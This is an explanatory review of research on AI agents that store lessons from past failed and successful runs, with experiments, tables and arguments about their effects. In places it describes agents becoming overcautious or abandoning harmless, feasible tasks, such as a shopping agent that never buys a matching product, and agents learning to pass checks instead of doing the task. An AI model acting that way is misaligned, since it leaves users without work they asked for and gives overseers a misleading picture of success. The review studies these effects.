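# Learning from Failure and Success in AI Agents with Persistent Memory

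## How an agent turns past runs into stored lessons

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web browser or a program that moves files, reads the result and chooses its next call, until it finishes or gives up. One attempt at a task is called a run. The model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which don't change in ordinary use. So an agent that failed a task on Monday starts the same task on Tuesday with no memory of the first attempt, unless another part of the system adds a record of it to the model's input.

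Persistent memory is text that the system keeps outside the weights and shows to the model again in later tasks. It can hold anything, from a user's preferred file format to the address of a dashboard. This section is about lessons, which are short pieces of advice that a model writes from one or more past runs. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compares an agent without memory to a person with dense amnesia, who can follow written office instructions but never learns the common errors and odd cases that a normal worker picks up on the job.

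Some lessons come from runs that went badly (failure lessons) and others from runs that went well (success lessons). The two kinds may affect an agent differently, and any difference matters for safety as well as performance.

### The memory loop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, put the arrangement into one line:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

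Here x is the new task, M is the store of lessons, and M(x) is the part of the store that the system selects for this task. The square brackets mean that M(x) and x are placed together in the model's input. π_θ is the model with weights θ, and y is what it does. The same task can lead to different behaviour later because M changes, even though θ never does.

The system builds up the memory M in a loop. First, the agent runs a task. Then a test built into the environment, a person, or very often a language model judges how the run went. A language model does this by reading the record of the run and answering "success" or "failure". In the write step, a model reads the finished run and decides what to store. Some systems skip the next step, consolidation, which merges, revises and deletes stored lessons. When a new task arrives, the system selects lessons and places them in the model's input,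 often in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. The new run then provides material for further lessons.

### From Reflexion to ACE

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent learned almost entirely from its failures. It got several tries at the same task. After a failed try, a model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and the agent read it before trying again. In a simulated household, one version used a crude test that detected failure when the agent had taken more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action that got the same response. A successful try ended the loop. The agent usually kept only one to three reflections, and they served a single task, so its memory mainly carried lessons between attempts rather than between tasks.

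*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons across tasks. Its agent first collects practice runs. A model then compares failed and successful runs of the same task, and separately looks for shared patterns in batches of successes from different tasks. It uses both to edit a single list of rules, by adding new rules and by rewriting, upvoting or downvoting existing ones. A new rule starts with a count of two and is removed when its count reaches zero. Failures help shape the rules, but the agent sees only successful runs as complete examples.

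In the online version of the system described in *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a model judges whether each run succeeded. The system turns the runs judged successful into workflows, which are reusable routines with specific details replaced by blanks ("dry cat food" becomes a blank for any product name), and stores nothing from the rest.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) returns to learning from failed runs as well as successful ones, with a separate instruction for each. A model first judges whether the run succeeded. If it judges the run a success, the same model must explain why it worked and draw out strategies that transfer to other tasks. If it judges the run a failure, it must reflect on the causes and write down lessons or ways to prevent a repeat. In either case, it may write at most three items, each with a title, a one-line description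 and a few sentences of content. The system adds these items to the store without pruning.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with consolidation. Its system, ACE, splits the work into three roles. A Generator does the task, a Reflector draws lessons from both successes and errors, and a Curator turns them into short entries in a "playbook". Each entry records how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code, not a language model, merges new entries into the playbook, and a further step removes near-duplicates. This design is meant to prevent what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. When they let a model rewrite a whole store at every step, one rewrite shrank it from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122, and the agent then did worse than with no memory.

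Of the five, ACE comes closest to treating successful and failed runs alike, since the same Reflector processes both. The other four treat them differently by design.

Commercial products now work similarly. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes notes that the model writes for itself, including corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed. Here the user judges the agent's work, and both kinds of feedback go into the same memory.

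### Origin, wording and effect

An agent's "learning from failure" can refer to a lesson's origin, wording or effect. The lesson may come from a run that went badly, it may tell the agent not to do something (an avoidance rule), or reading it may lead the agent to hold back where it used to act. A lesson often fits only one or two of these descriptions.

A lesson from a failed run can tell an agent to do something extra rather than forbid something. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a study of agents that must find the right tools in a large collection, gives an example. A user preparing a class presentation wanted a fact about the number 42, some links on diversity, equity and inclusion, and an example of how people use the word "excellent". An agent without memory ran one broad search for tools. It found a dictionary tool but nothing for the other two items, and it made up plausible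 links instead of searching again. The natural lesson is "search separately for each part of the request". With lessons from both failures and successes in memory, the agent ran three separate searches.

A lesson's wording may not show whether it came from a success or a failure. In the study, one lesson drawn from success was to break up bundles of classroom requests. On another task, the lessons drawn from failure focused on splitting the request by type of evidence, which is nearly the same advice.

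In a similar case from Reflexion, an agent told to examine a mug with a desk lamp fetched the mug first, went looking for a lamp and failed. Its reflection ends with a plan to go to desk 1, find the lamp, then look for the mug.

Some lessons from failure make an agent less cautious. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* gives an example from file-handling tasks, where the lesson is to trust a tool's success message and stop checking again afterwards. In another, from travel booking, the lesson is to try the credentials a user has supplied before asking for more. Successful runs can also teach restraint. If an agent rightly turns down a harmful request, the run went well, and the lesson is to refuse such requests.

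The designer also partly determines how lessons are worded. The model that wrote those examples was instructed to phrase failure lessons as "constructive conditional guidance", so their positive tone is expected. The study acknowledges that it did not separate the effect of a lesson's origin from the effect of its guidance. Any comparison of "failure memory" with "success memory" has this problem unless the experimenters hold the wording constant.

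### One failed export

A bias toward one kind of lesson can enter in four places: which runs happen, what the model writes, what the system keeps, and what it shows. An invented job, based on a sample task in Nakayashiki (2026), *Lessons from Luck*, illustrates them.

Every night an agent exports the day's sales records to a storage folder. It can use either of two tools, Ellery or Zanric, which do the same thing at the same cost. Over the last 240 runs of each, Ellery succeeded 202 times (84%) and Zanric 145 times (60%). Tonight the agent rightly picks Ellery, but Ellery returns a "temporarily unavailable" error, the export fails, and somebody has to redo it by hand.

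The judge marks the run a failure. The error message makes that easy here, but on a set of web-shopping tasks, the model Ouyang and colleagues used as judge matched the true outcome only about 73% of the time. Even a correct verdict records only that the export failed, not whether choosing Ellery was a mistake.

At the write step, Agent Workflow Memory would store nothing. ReasoningBank would give the model the record and its failure instruction, which tells the model to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it. That instruction doesn't include the option of concluding that nothing needs to change, though Nakayashiki tried a version that does. The model's failure lesson might still be "keep using the tool with the better long-run record", but it could also be "when Ellery fails, switch to Zanric".

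Nakayashiki quotes real lessons of both sorts, each written after a single chance failure of the better tool. On a shipping job, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 advised staying with that tool, because it normally failed in roughly one run out of eight. On a backup job, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max advised trying the other tool in the same run whenever the first one fails. This is sensible advice about recovery and prohibits nothing, but it still led the model to avoid the better tool. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson before the next run and began with the less reliable tool.

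Suppose the switching lesson goes into the store. ReasoningBank would keep it indefinitely. ExpeL would remove it after two downvotes if it received no upvotes in the meantime, and ACE would count how often it helped or misled. Votes and counts need evidence, and some lessons produce more of it than others. "Use Zanric first" leads to a failed export about four nights in ten, and those failures can count against it. If the model had instead written "after an error like this, leave the next export to a person", the agent would not attempt the export, so there would be no failed run to give the system a reason to delete the rule.

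When the same job runs again tomorrow, the system has to choose which lessons to show the agent. By default, ReasoningBank finds the single most similar past task and shows the lessons from that run. It measures similarity on the task description, which is identical every night, so a run from one unlucky night scores the same as each of the good runs. ExpeL would show its full list of rules. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of notes, whichever limit comes first.

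An agent doesn't have to follow a lesson it is shown. ReasoningBank's prompt tells the agent to discuss at each step whether to use each lesson, and Anthropic describes Claude Code's notes as context that the product does not enforce.

If the agent follows the switching lesson, it opens with Zanric every night, so only Zanric's record grows. Ellery's record stays at 202 successes and 39 failures, and the agent gets no new successes with Ellery to weigh against the bad night. This is called the hot stove effect. An agent tries an option less often after it disappoints, so it seldom corrects a wrongly low opinion of that option. In this example the agent can still consult a long log, but many agents would have only the lesson to go on.

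### Lessons arrive after the tests

Everything in the export example happens after developers have trained, tested and released the model. If the testers ran the agent with an empty store M, they learned how π_θ behaves in that condition, but a user six months later is working with a different M.

Herd explains what this means for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Most of what an agent remembers will be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in, but some of it could change how the agent applies its values. In Herd's example, an agent concludes that "people" includes certain animals or AI systems, and stores that conclusion. Its commitment to being helpful and harmless to people would then cover different cases, even though its weights had not changed. The lessons in the export job are far more modest, but they raise the same difficulty, because nobody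 had tested the agent with "leave the next export to a person" in its input.

Stored lessons have an advantage over weights because people can read them. Claude Code's notes are plain text files that a user can open, edit or delete. This helps only if someone reads them, and even then, a lesson that seems harmless can have an unexpected effect, as the backup lesson did.

The alignment question is how these lessons affect an agent's behavior after training and testing end. They might make the agent usefully cautious, so that it holds back, checks or asks when acting would do harm. They might make it over-refuse, declining or abandoning tasks that are harmless and feasible. They might also make it more willing to act when it should stop.

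Researchers take three positions on the value of lessons from failure and success. The first is that failure teaches more, because a failed run exposes something the agent could not yet do, while a success mostly confirms what it could already do. The second is that lessons from failure do harm, because they can turn bad luck or a misread cause into a lasting rule that makes the agent perform worse or avoid trying. The third is that remembered successes are the greater danger, because a memory full of completed tasks makes an agent more likely to proceed when it should refuse. Zhao and colleagues support this third position in their study of safety risks.

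## The case for learning mainly from failure

An agent can consider only a limited number of lessons at once. Someone who thinks agents learn more from failure can therefore accept that they also learn from success, and still argue that most of those lessons should come from runs that went badly.

### What happens if nothing changes

The AI safety researcher Martín Soto gave a very general argument for this view. He began by asking why human brains dwell on the negative and why bodies seem to feel more pain than pleasure. The explanation he had usually heard was that our ancestors met many catastrophes worth running from and few opportunities of the same size, since dying reduces a person's expected number of descendants more than having sex once increases it. Soto looked for a reason that didn't depend on the ancestral environment.

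Suppose a learning process keeps adjusting a system. When the system acts and the result is good, the process could make that action even more likely, but the system will act the same way next time without any adjustment. When the result is bad, the system will repeat its mistake unless the process adjusts it. Skipping an adjustment therefore does more harm after a failure than after a success. Soto concluded that, on average across environments, punishing failures is more valuable than reinforcing successes.

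The argument for learning mainly from failure suits agents with persistent memory, because their weights stay the same between tasks. An agent that filed an expense report correctly will probably file the next one correctly even if it stores nothing, but one that sent the report to the wrong department will probably repeat the mistake unless a stored lesson prevents it.

Soto listed several reasons why this argument is incomplete. One is noise, since the same system may not behave the same way twice. Another is that corrections can weaken good behavior elsewhere, so the learning process has to reinforce that behavior to keep it. For an agent with memory, this would happen if a rule from one failed task also changed how it handled tasks that had been going well.

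Soto also considered learning processes with no zero point between good and bad, and at first thought they were very unlike current machine learning. A reader objected that current training has no zero point either, because it follows the slope of a loss function, and adding a constant to the loss does not change the slope. Soto agreed that he had been wrong, then suggested that a learner acting in the world would probably form a baseline from past rewards and treat results as good or bad relative to it. Memory systems mostly avoid this problem because a judge labels each run a success or a failure.

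Noise is the more serious problem for agents. Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, ran an agent three times on each test task, with and without lessons from earlier runs. The lessons raised the share of tasks that the agent completed all three times by 8.3 percentage points on one type of task and 10.6 on another. They had a smaller effect on the share it completed at least once. So the lessons mainly helped the agent succeed consistently on tasks it had completed only some of the time. Soto's argument assumes that the agent would have repeated those successes without the lessons.

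### Rare outcomes carry more information

A second argument comes from information theory, which measures how surprising an outcome is. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of information, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. For an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks:

success: −log₂(0.8) = 0.32 bits

failure: −log₂(0.2) = 2.32 bits

If an agent fails in 20 of 100 runs, each failure carries about seven times as much information as each success. Although successes are four times as common, the failures still carry more information in total, about 46 bits compared with about 26.

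The balance depends entirely on the success rate:

| Success rate | Bits per success | Bits per failure | Total from successes, per 100 runs | Total from failures, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.32 | 0.32 | 46 | 26 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 26 | 46 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 7 | 22 |

An agent that fails four tasks in five learns more from the one that succeeds. The argument for learning mainly from failure is therefore an argument for studying whichever outcome is rarer, and it favors failure only once an agent succeeds at most of its tasks.

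Something similar happens when developers train a model's weights. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the size of each adjustment depends on how far an attempt's score is from the group's average. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each attempt counts in a group of eight. If one attempt succeeds and seven fail, the success is weighted at about 2.65 and each failure at about −0.38, while if seven succeed and one fails, the failure is weighted at about −2.65 and each success at about 0.38.

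Pang and colleagues built a training method on this symmetry. Each update uses one hard problem, for its rare successes, and one easy problem, for its rare failures. On a math competition test, the trained model solved 97.0% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 94.0% when the researchers chose the two problems by a more common criterion. These results give no reason to leave out the rare successes.

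An outcome can also be surprising without being useful. In the export example, Ellery failed on about 16% of nights, so its failure carried about 2.7 bits, but Ellery was still the agent's best choice for the next night.

### A failed check proves more than a passed one

The judge's verdicts may also be more reliable for failures than for successes. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes may still have a bug that the tests didn't cover. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write programs for competition problems and ran the public tests that come with each problem. Every program that failed was wrong, since a correct program must pass these tests. Of the programs that passed, 21% were wrong on one set of problems and 65% on another.

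The pattern also held when the model checked its own answers to olympiad math problems. About 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted. However, it caught only about one in eight wrong answers.

An agent's memory of "successes" may therefore contain many runs that only looked successful. An agent that copies them could learn to pass the check rather than do the task. The advantage of learning from failure shrinks outside programming and math, where a run can fail through bad luck, as the nightly export did.

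Wrong answers can also clarify the boundary between correct and incorrect, which right answers can leave vague. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions. During a critical phase of training, examples that included wrong answers improved the model much more, per example, than right answers alone. Near-misses (plausible but incorrect answers) had the most influence, and training on right answers did little to lower the probability the model gave them.

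### When one mistake is expensive

Some mistakes do far more harm than the caution that would have prevented them. Nesse (2018) explained many of the body's defenses this way in *The smoke detector principle*. Coughing, vomiting and anxiety usually do little harm, while failing to respond to a real danger can be fatal. A well-tuned defense will therefore often go off when nothing is wrong, like a smoke detector in a kitchen.

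The same reasoning gives an agent a threshold. Let p be the chance that an action does harm, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of a false alarm, which here means holding back from something harmless. Acting costs pH on average, and holding back costs (1 − p)C. Holding back is the better choice when

(1 − p)C < pH, or equivalently p > C/(C + H)

With C = 1 and H = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. An agent should then avoid an action that is 98% likely to be harmless.

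Nesse's formula differs slightly. In his example, someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, and staying when there is one means losing 10,000. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, again 1%. Nesse adds that 99% of such responses will be false alarms, and that this is normal. That figure applies only to noises at the threshold, since louder noises are better evidence of lions.

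The two formulas apply to different kinds of caution. An agent that declines a task loses something only if the task was harmless, so its threshold is C/(C + H). An agent that stops to ask the user takes up the user's time whether or not the task is harmful, as with running from the noise, so its threshold is C/H. The two thresholds are nearly equal when H is much larger than C. When C and H are equal, declining makes sense above a 50% chance of harm, but asking never reduces the expected loss.

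This is the strongest argument for keeping lessons about actions like deleting files, sending money or publishing private data. One bad experience can't show that an action is usually dangerous, but it can push the estimated risk above 1%. A rule may then be worth following even though it will be wrong most times the agent applies it.

The argument is much weaker for everyday failures. If an unsuccessful search wastes a few tool calls and avoiding the search does about as much harm, the threshold is near 50%. Small losses from false alarms can also add up. Suppose an agent stores "never delete a folder" when only one deletion in 1,000 does harm. With the figures above, obeying the rule 1,000 times loses 999 units, compared with 100 for ignoring it.

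Nesse points out that better information reduces false alarms without making anyone less safe. For the agent, that would mean a lesson such as "look inside a folder before deleting it", which keeps most of the protection and lets the work continue. The calculation also doesn't depend on where a rule came from. A developer who already knows that deletion is risky can write the rule before the agent makes a mistake.

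### Experiential Reflective Learning on Gaia2

The main experiments on agents measure ordinary task success, so they test the first few arguments better than the one about serious harm. The result that most favors learning from failure comes from Allard and colleagues' system, Experiential Reflective Learning. A model receives each finished run and its outcome, then writes an analysis and a guideline that names a trigger and an action to take. When a new task arrives, another model picks the 20 most relevant lessons.

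They tested it on Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. In Search tasks the agent finds information, and in Execution tasks it carries out a series of actions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, first collected lessons from 244 tasks. It then attempted 28 Search tasks and 48 Execution tasks, three times each. These used the same apps as the first 244 tasks but different contacts, files and calendars.

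| Lessons shown | Search | Execution | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 43.1% | 48.3% |
| From failures only | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| From successes only | 47.6% | 52.1% | 49.9% |
| From both | 60.7% | 51.4% | 56.1% |

Failure lessons raised the success rate by 14.3 percentage points on Search and 6.9 points on Execution. Success lessons raised it by 9.0 points on Execution but lowered it by 6.0 points on Search, so failure lessons were the only single kind to improve both. Allard and colleagues suggest that failure lessons help a search by ruling out strategies that don't work, while success lessons help execution by letting the agent repeat sequences that do.

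These percentages come from a small number of runs. On Search, the agent completed 57 of 84 runs with failure lessons, 45 with no lessons and 40 with success lessons. On Execution, success lessons beat failure lessons by three runs out of 144. The average gives Search and Execution equal weight, although there were fewer Search tasks. If every run counts equally, the agent completed 57% of runs with failure lessons and 50% with success lessons, a gap of about six points instead of nine.

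In another of their tests, a simpler method chose the lessons, and showing the agent three lessons instead of two raised its Search score from 44.1% to 57.1%. With only 28 tasks, the extra lesson probably doesn't explain the whole 13-point increase, so some of the 14-point gain from failure lessons may be luck too.

In the main experiment, the agent gathered its lessons without access to earlier ones. An agent in daily use would read its old lessons while collecting new ones, so Allard and colleagues tested this too. Failure lessons alone then averaged 54.3%, down from 58.9% in the main experiment, compared with 50.7% for both kinds together. Their explanation is that an agent with guidance makes fewer and narrower mistakes, so its later lessons don't cover the naive errors that new tasks provoke. This weakens the argument from rarity, because as an agent improves, its failures become more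 surprising but may also become too peculiar to teach much about the next task.

Many of these failure lessons tell the agent what to do, not what to avoid. In one run, the agent entered people's names in an email tool that needed addresses, and the lesson was to look up each name in the contacts first. In another, it rescheduled an event by creating a new one but forgot to delete the original. The lesson was to create the replacement and then delete the old event, which the agent later did correctly when replacing a series of wine tastings. The result on Gaia2 supports learning from failure, but it gives little support for filling a memory with prohibitions.

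### Dual-Polarity Memory

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* describes a larger experiment with a system called Dual-Polarity Memory. The experiment switched failure lessons and success lessons on and off separately, giving four conditions. An agent running on GPT-5.5 worked through four sequences of 200 tasks, with each sequence written for an invented user such as a student or a shopper. After every 20 tasks, the model wrote new lessons and merged them into its memory, keeping at most ten of each kind. The agent had no memory during the first 20 tasks of each sequence, and these didn't count, which leaves 720 task runs per condition.

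The agent couldn't see its tools at the start and had to search for them, so the experiment measured whether it found the right tools, called them, and made the correct calls. It also measured how many of the agent's calls were correct, how many turns it took, and whether its final answer dealt with every part of the request.

| | No lessons | Failure only | Success only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
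| Right tools found | 75.2% | 81.0% | 78.7% | 81.1% |
| Right tools called | 68.0% | 73.9% | 72.2% | 74.5% |
| Required calls made correctly | 66.0% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 72.4% |
| Share of the agent's calls that were correct | 50.5% | 49.0% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Turns per task | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Final answers correct | 68.1% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

The agent found more of the right tools with failure lessons than with success lessons (p = 0.002) and called more of them (p = 0.018), but it also made more wasted calls and took more turns (both p < 0.001). On one request that needed ten pieces of evidence on several topics, the agent without lessons searched once and chose tools for only 20% of what the user wanted. With either kind of lesson, it made 16 tool calls and raised this to 80%, but it needed ten turns with failure lessons and five with success lessons. It didn't get the final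 answer fully right in any of these conditions.

The final answer matters most to a user, and failure lessons gave no advantage on that measure. Agents with success lessons scored 1.2 points higher, or about nine tasks in 720, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents with any of the three kinds of memory did better than agents with none.

The best evidence for learning from failure comes from adding failure lessons to an agent that already had success lessons. All three measures of coverage improved (p ≤ 0.002), although the share of correct calls fell slightly and the agent used more tokens. Failure lessons evidently contained something that success lessons had missed. But adding success lessons to failure lessons also helped, reducing turns and wasted calls with no loss of coverage.

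The setting favored failure lessons. The agent received a failure message whenever it called a wrong tool, or the right tool with wrong parameters, and the benchmark's tools had no random outages. An agent with real tools would often have to guess whether an error was its own fault, so failure lessons might do worse there. Even in this simpler setting, they didn't produce more correct answers than success lessons. The study also can't separate the effect of the failures from that of the lessons' constructive wording.

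### Prohibitions and directives in coding agents

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on wording from the rule files that programmers write for coding agents. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They kept those of its 500 tasks that the agent solved only some of the time, since rules could make no visible difference to the rest.

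In the experiment that matters most here, they gave the agent 18 handwritten rules and removed them one at a time. The agent solved 65.7% of 35 tasks with the full set. If its score fell by more than five points without a rule, they counted the rule as helpful, and if the score rose by more than five points, they counted it as harmful. Eleven rules made little difference. The other seven split neatly:

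| Rule | Type | Estimated effect of having the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | Prohibition | +20.0 points |
| Do not install new dependencies | Prohibition | +8.6 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | Prohibition | +5.7 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Directive | −8.6 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | Directive | −11.4 |
| Read existing test files | Directive | −14.3 |
| Follow existing code style | Directive | −14.3 |

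Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation similar to Soto's argument. A capable agent already knows how to fix bugs, so a directive gives it extra work that competes with the fix. A prohibition matters only when the agent is about to do something it shouldn't.

Their data provide only weak evidence, though. One task out of 35 is worth 2.9 points, so the rule about unrelated files counts as helpful because of a net change of two tasks. Only the rule against refactoring had a significant effect individually (p = 0.016), and it wouldn't remain significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The split between prohibitions and directives has a p-value of 0.029 with the five-point threshold. The p-value rises to 0.067 at seven points and 0.25 at ten, where only one prohibition and three directives remain. A test without a threshold gives about 0.13.

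Other results from the same work give no sign that prohibitions are better than other rules. On 58 tasks, the agent solved 50.0% without rules and 63.8% with either a carefully chosen set or rules drawn at random from other people's projects. Zhang and colleagues think that having rules may make the model more careful, whatever their content. In a direct comparison of rule types, the agent solved 63.8% with instructions about tools and process and 60.3% with safety rules, which are mostly prohibitions. That difference was not significant.

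They also tested each of the 18 rules alone on 17 tasks that the agent normally solved. "Do not install new dependencies", one of the three helpful prohibitions, was among the worst. The agent failed four of the 17 tasks with it, though a couple of failures would be normal even without a rule. On the 35 tasks, the agent did no better with all 18 rules than with none, which gave scores between 68.6% and 74.3%.

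The experiment's largest limitation as evidence about learning from failure is that people wrote these rules as general good practice, and no agent learned them from a failed run. The benchmark also rewards small, targeted fixes, which may be why forbidding unrelated changes helps. At most, the experiment suggests that lessons can work well as prohibitions if the agent is already competent and its typical mistake is doing too much.

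### Training only on wrong answers

Researchers have also used failures to train a model's weights. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a math model only on its wrong answers, making them less likely. Its accuracy on a standard math test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, almost as high as with methods that also reward right answers (76.3% and 76.6%). Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 96.9% of problems at least once, compared with 91.2% for a model trained only on right answers, which had narrowed the range of solutions it tried. Later work found limits to this approach. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a related model whose accuracy on logic puzzles started at 1.5%. Training on wrong answers alone didn't change that, while right answers alone raised it to 24.8% and both together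 raised it to 42.6%. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that each of three models needed both kinds of answer to do best, and that training one of them on wrong answers alone eventually produced garbled text. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues got better results than a standard method by learning only from failed checks, but their method ignores any problem on which every attempt failed. These limits arise because when a wrong answer becomes less likely, its probability passes to the model's other answers in proportion to how likely they already were. That helps if the model's next most likely answer is usually good, but does little if the model has no good answers yet. A stored prohibition has the same weakness, because it removes one option and leaves the agent to find a better one.

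## The case that failure lessons make agents worse

A lesson helps only if the agent reads it at the right moment, and that moment is hard to identify when the lesson is about what to avoid. Bicking (2025) ran into this problem while working on memory for language models, as described in *Negative memories in both human and LLMs*. "Ian lives in Minneapolis" is easy to retrieve because it matches any conversation about travel, homes or the city. A note that Ian dislikes compliments from the AI has no such match, because the model needs it just before complimenting him, when compliments may not have come up in the conversation. Bicking concluded that a memory system has to give negative memories priority and retrieve them differently.

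The simplest way to give a lesson priority is to show it all the time, as ExpeL does. Some designers instead ask the model to write a cue for when the lesson applies. In *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), the prompt for analyzing failed runs requires a "when to use" entry for each lesson. This works when the cue appears in the task description, such as a request to send an email, but less well when it arises halfway through a run. Most systems choose lessons before the run starts and keep them in the model's input until it ends.

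*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that failure lessons usually depend on cues of that kind. Its example is "if repeated searches return nothing relevant, broaden the query", which is good advice when searches are failing but bad advice when the agent has just found what it wanted. An agent that always sees the rule has to decide at every step whether the rule applies, and often decides wrongly.

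Some simple arithmetic shows how a sound lesson can do harm overall. Suppose a failure occurs in a share f of runs. The lesson raises the success rate by b in those runs and lowers it by m in all the others. The overall change is

f × b − (1 − f) × m

If a failure occurs in one run in ten and a lesson prevents it in three in ten of those runs, the gain is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percentage points. The lesson does net harm if it causes more than one in thirty of the remaining runs to fail. When the failure is rarer, it takes fewer of these new failures to cancel the benefit.

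### Taking failure lessons out of ACE

Ji and colleagues tested this on ACE's playbook, using two benchmarks. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request, and earns a reward of up to 1. Mind2Web Replay uses recorded tasks from real websites, and the score is the share of recorded steps the agent completes in order. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters. ACE built its playbook on 50 tasks, and the researchers scored the agent on 50 others, averaging over five runs.

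| Memory | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| ACE's full playbook | 0.335 | 0.562 |
| ACE's playbook without failure lessons | 0.391 | 0.643 |

Removing the failure lessons improved both scores, though the full playbook was still much better than no memory. Removing them also shortened the playbook, which might have helped regardless of what the deleted text was about.

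One WebShop run shows what can go wrong. ACE had learned three recovery rules from an earlier shopping task and kept them in the agent's input. On a later task, the agent found a product and recognized that it matched the request. It then kept comparing alternatives without taking another action, so it bought nothing. To the customer, this would look much like an agent declining a harmless request.

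The run is a good illustration but weak evidence, and the averages are more informative, because this model often fails to buy anything. In a separate experiment, the agent without memory made a purchase in only 23 of 100 WebShop tasks.

### Showing lessons only during a failure

Deleting the lessons also discards whatever help they gave. Sentry, the system that Ji and colleagues built, keeps them in a separate playbook and shows them to the agent only when something goes wrong. It works in four steps:

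1. Detect. At each step, a model looks at the agent's current action and its last five rounds of reasoning, action and result. If the action is invalid, Sentry asks the agent to correct it. If the action is valid, Sentry looks for loops, stalls, endless exploration, stopping at the wrong time, and claims or actions that don't fit what the agent has observed.
2. Retrieve. Sentry labels the failure and finds lessons with the same failure type and at least one matching label. It gives the agent up to five of them, along with a diagnosis.
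3. Verify. After the next ten rounds, a model judges whether the agent has stopped making that mistake and resumed useful work. It doesn't see the task's final score.
4. Store. If the agent recovered, Sentry writes a new lesson from the episode. If it didn't, Sentry stores nothing.

A sample playbook from WebShop shows why the timing matters. One entry tells the agent to commit once an item page shows enough evidence instead of opening more unrelated products. Another tells it not to claim that no match exists after checking one page of irrelevant results. Each entry corrects a real mistake, but at the wrong moment the first encourages the agent to commit too early and the second encourages it to search too long.

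Ji and colleagues compared Sentry with four other systems that monitor an agent and step in, none of which learns from its repairs:

| Benchmark | Agent alone | Best of the four | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (reward) | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld, tasks using everyday apps (checks passed) | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite, software bugs (bugs fixed) | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay (completion) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.736 |

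Some of this improvement comes from detecting failures and asking for another try, which needs no memory. A second experiment isolates the effect of the lessons by giving every version the same detector and repair procedures.

| Stored lessons | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Fixed playbook, shown only during matching failures | 0.364 | 0.651 |
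| Same playbook, also in view all the time | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Shown only during matching failures, with new lessons added | 0.495 | 0.729 |

The lessons helped when the agent saw them during a failure. Keeping the whole playbook in view as well removed 60% of that benefit on WebShop and 44% on Mind2Web Replay, even though the agent still saw the relevant lessons when it was failing.

The results were worse still when Sentry gave guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not it had found a failure. WebShop reward fell to 0.136, compared with 0.170 for the agent working alone, and the AppWorld score also fell below the unassisted agent's. This is the most direct evidence that the guidance helps only under some conditions, because the same kind of guidance had helped when Sentry gave it selectively.

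Ji and colleagues also took 200 moments at which Sentry was about to offer guidance and continued each run twice from the same state, once with the guidance and once without. Neither continuation got any further help. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 121 cases with guidance and 67 without. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25. So even well-timed advice left the agent worse off in one case out of eight, though some of those losses would be ordinary variation between runs. The test covers diagnosis, general instructions and lessons together, so it can't show how much the lessons contributed.

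### Failed actions in the agent's own history

Even an agent without stored lessons reads about its failures, because its failed actions and the resulting error messages stay in its input for the rest of the run. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects later decisions. They ran Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and calculated what share of each run's history was failed actions and error messages. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no such text and in 6.7% of runs where such text made up at least 40% of the history.

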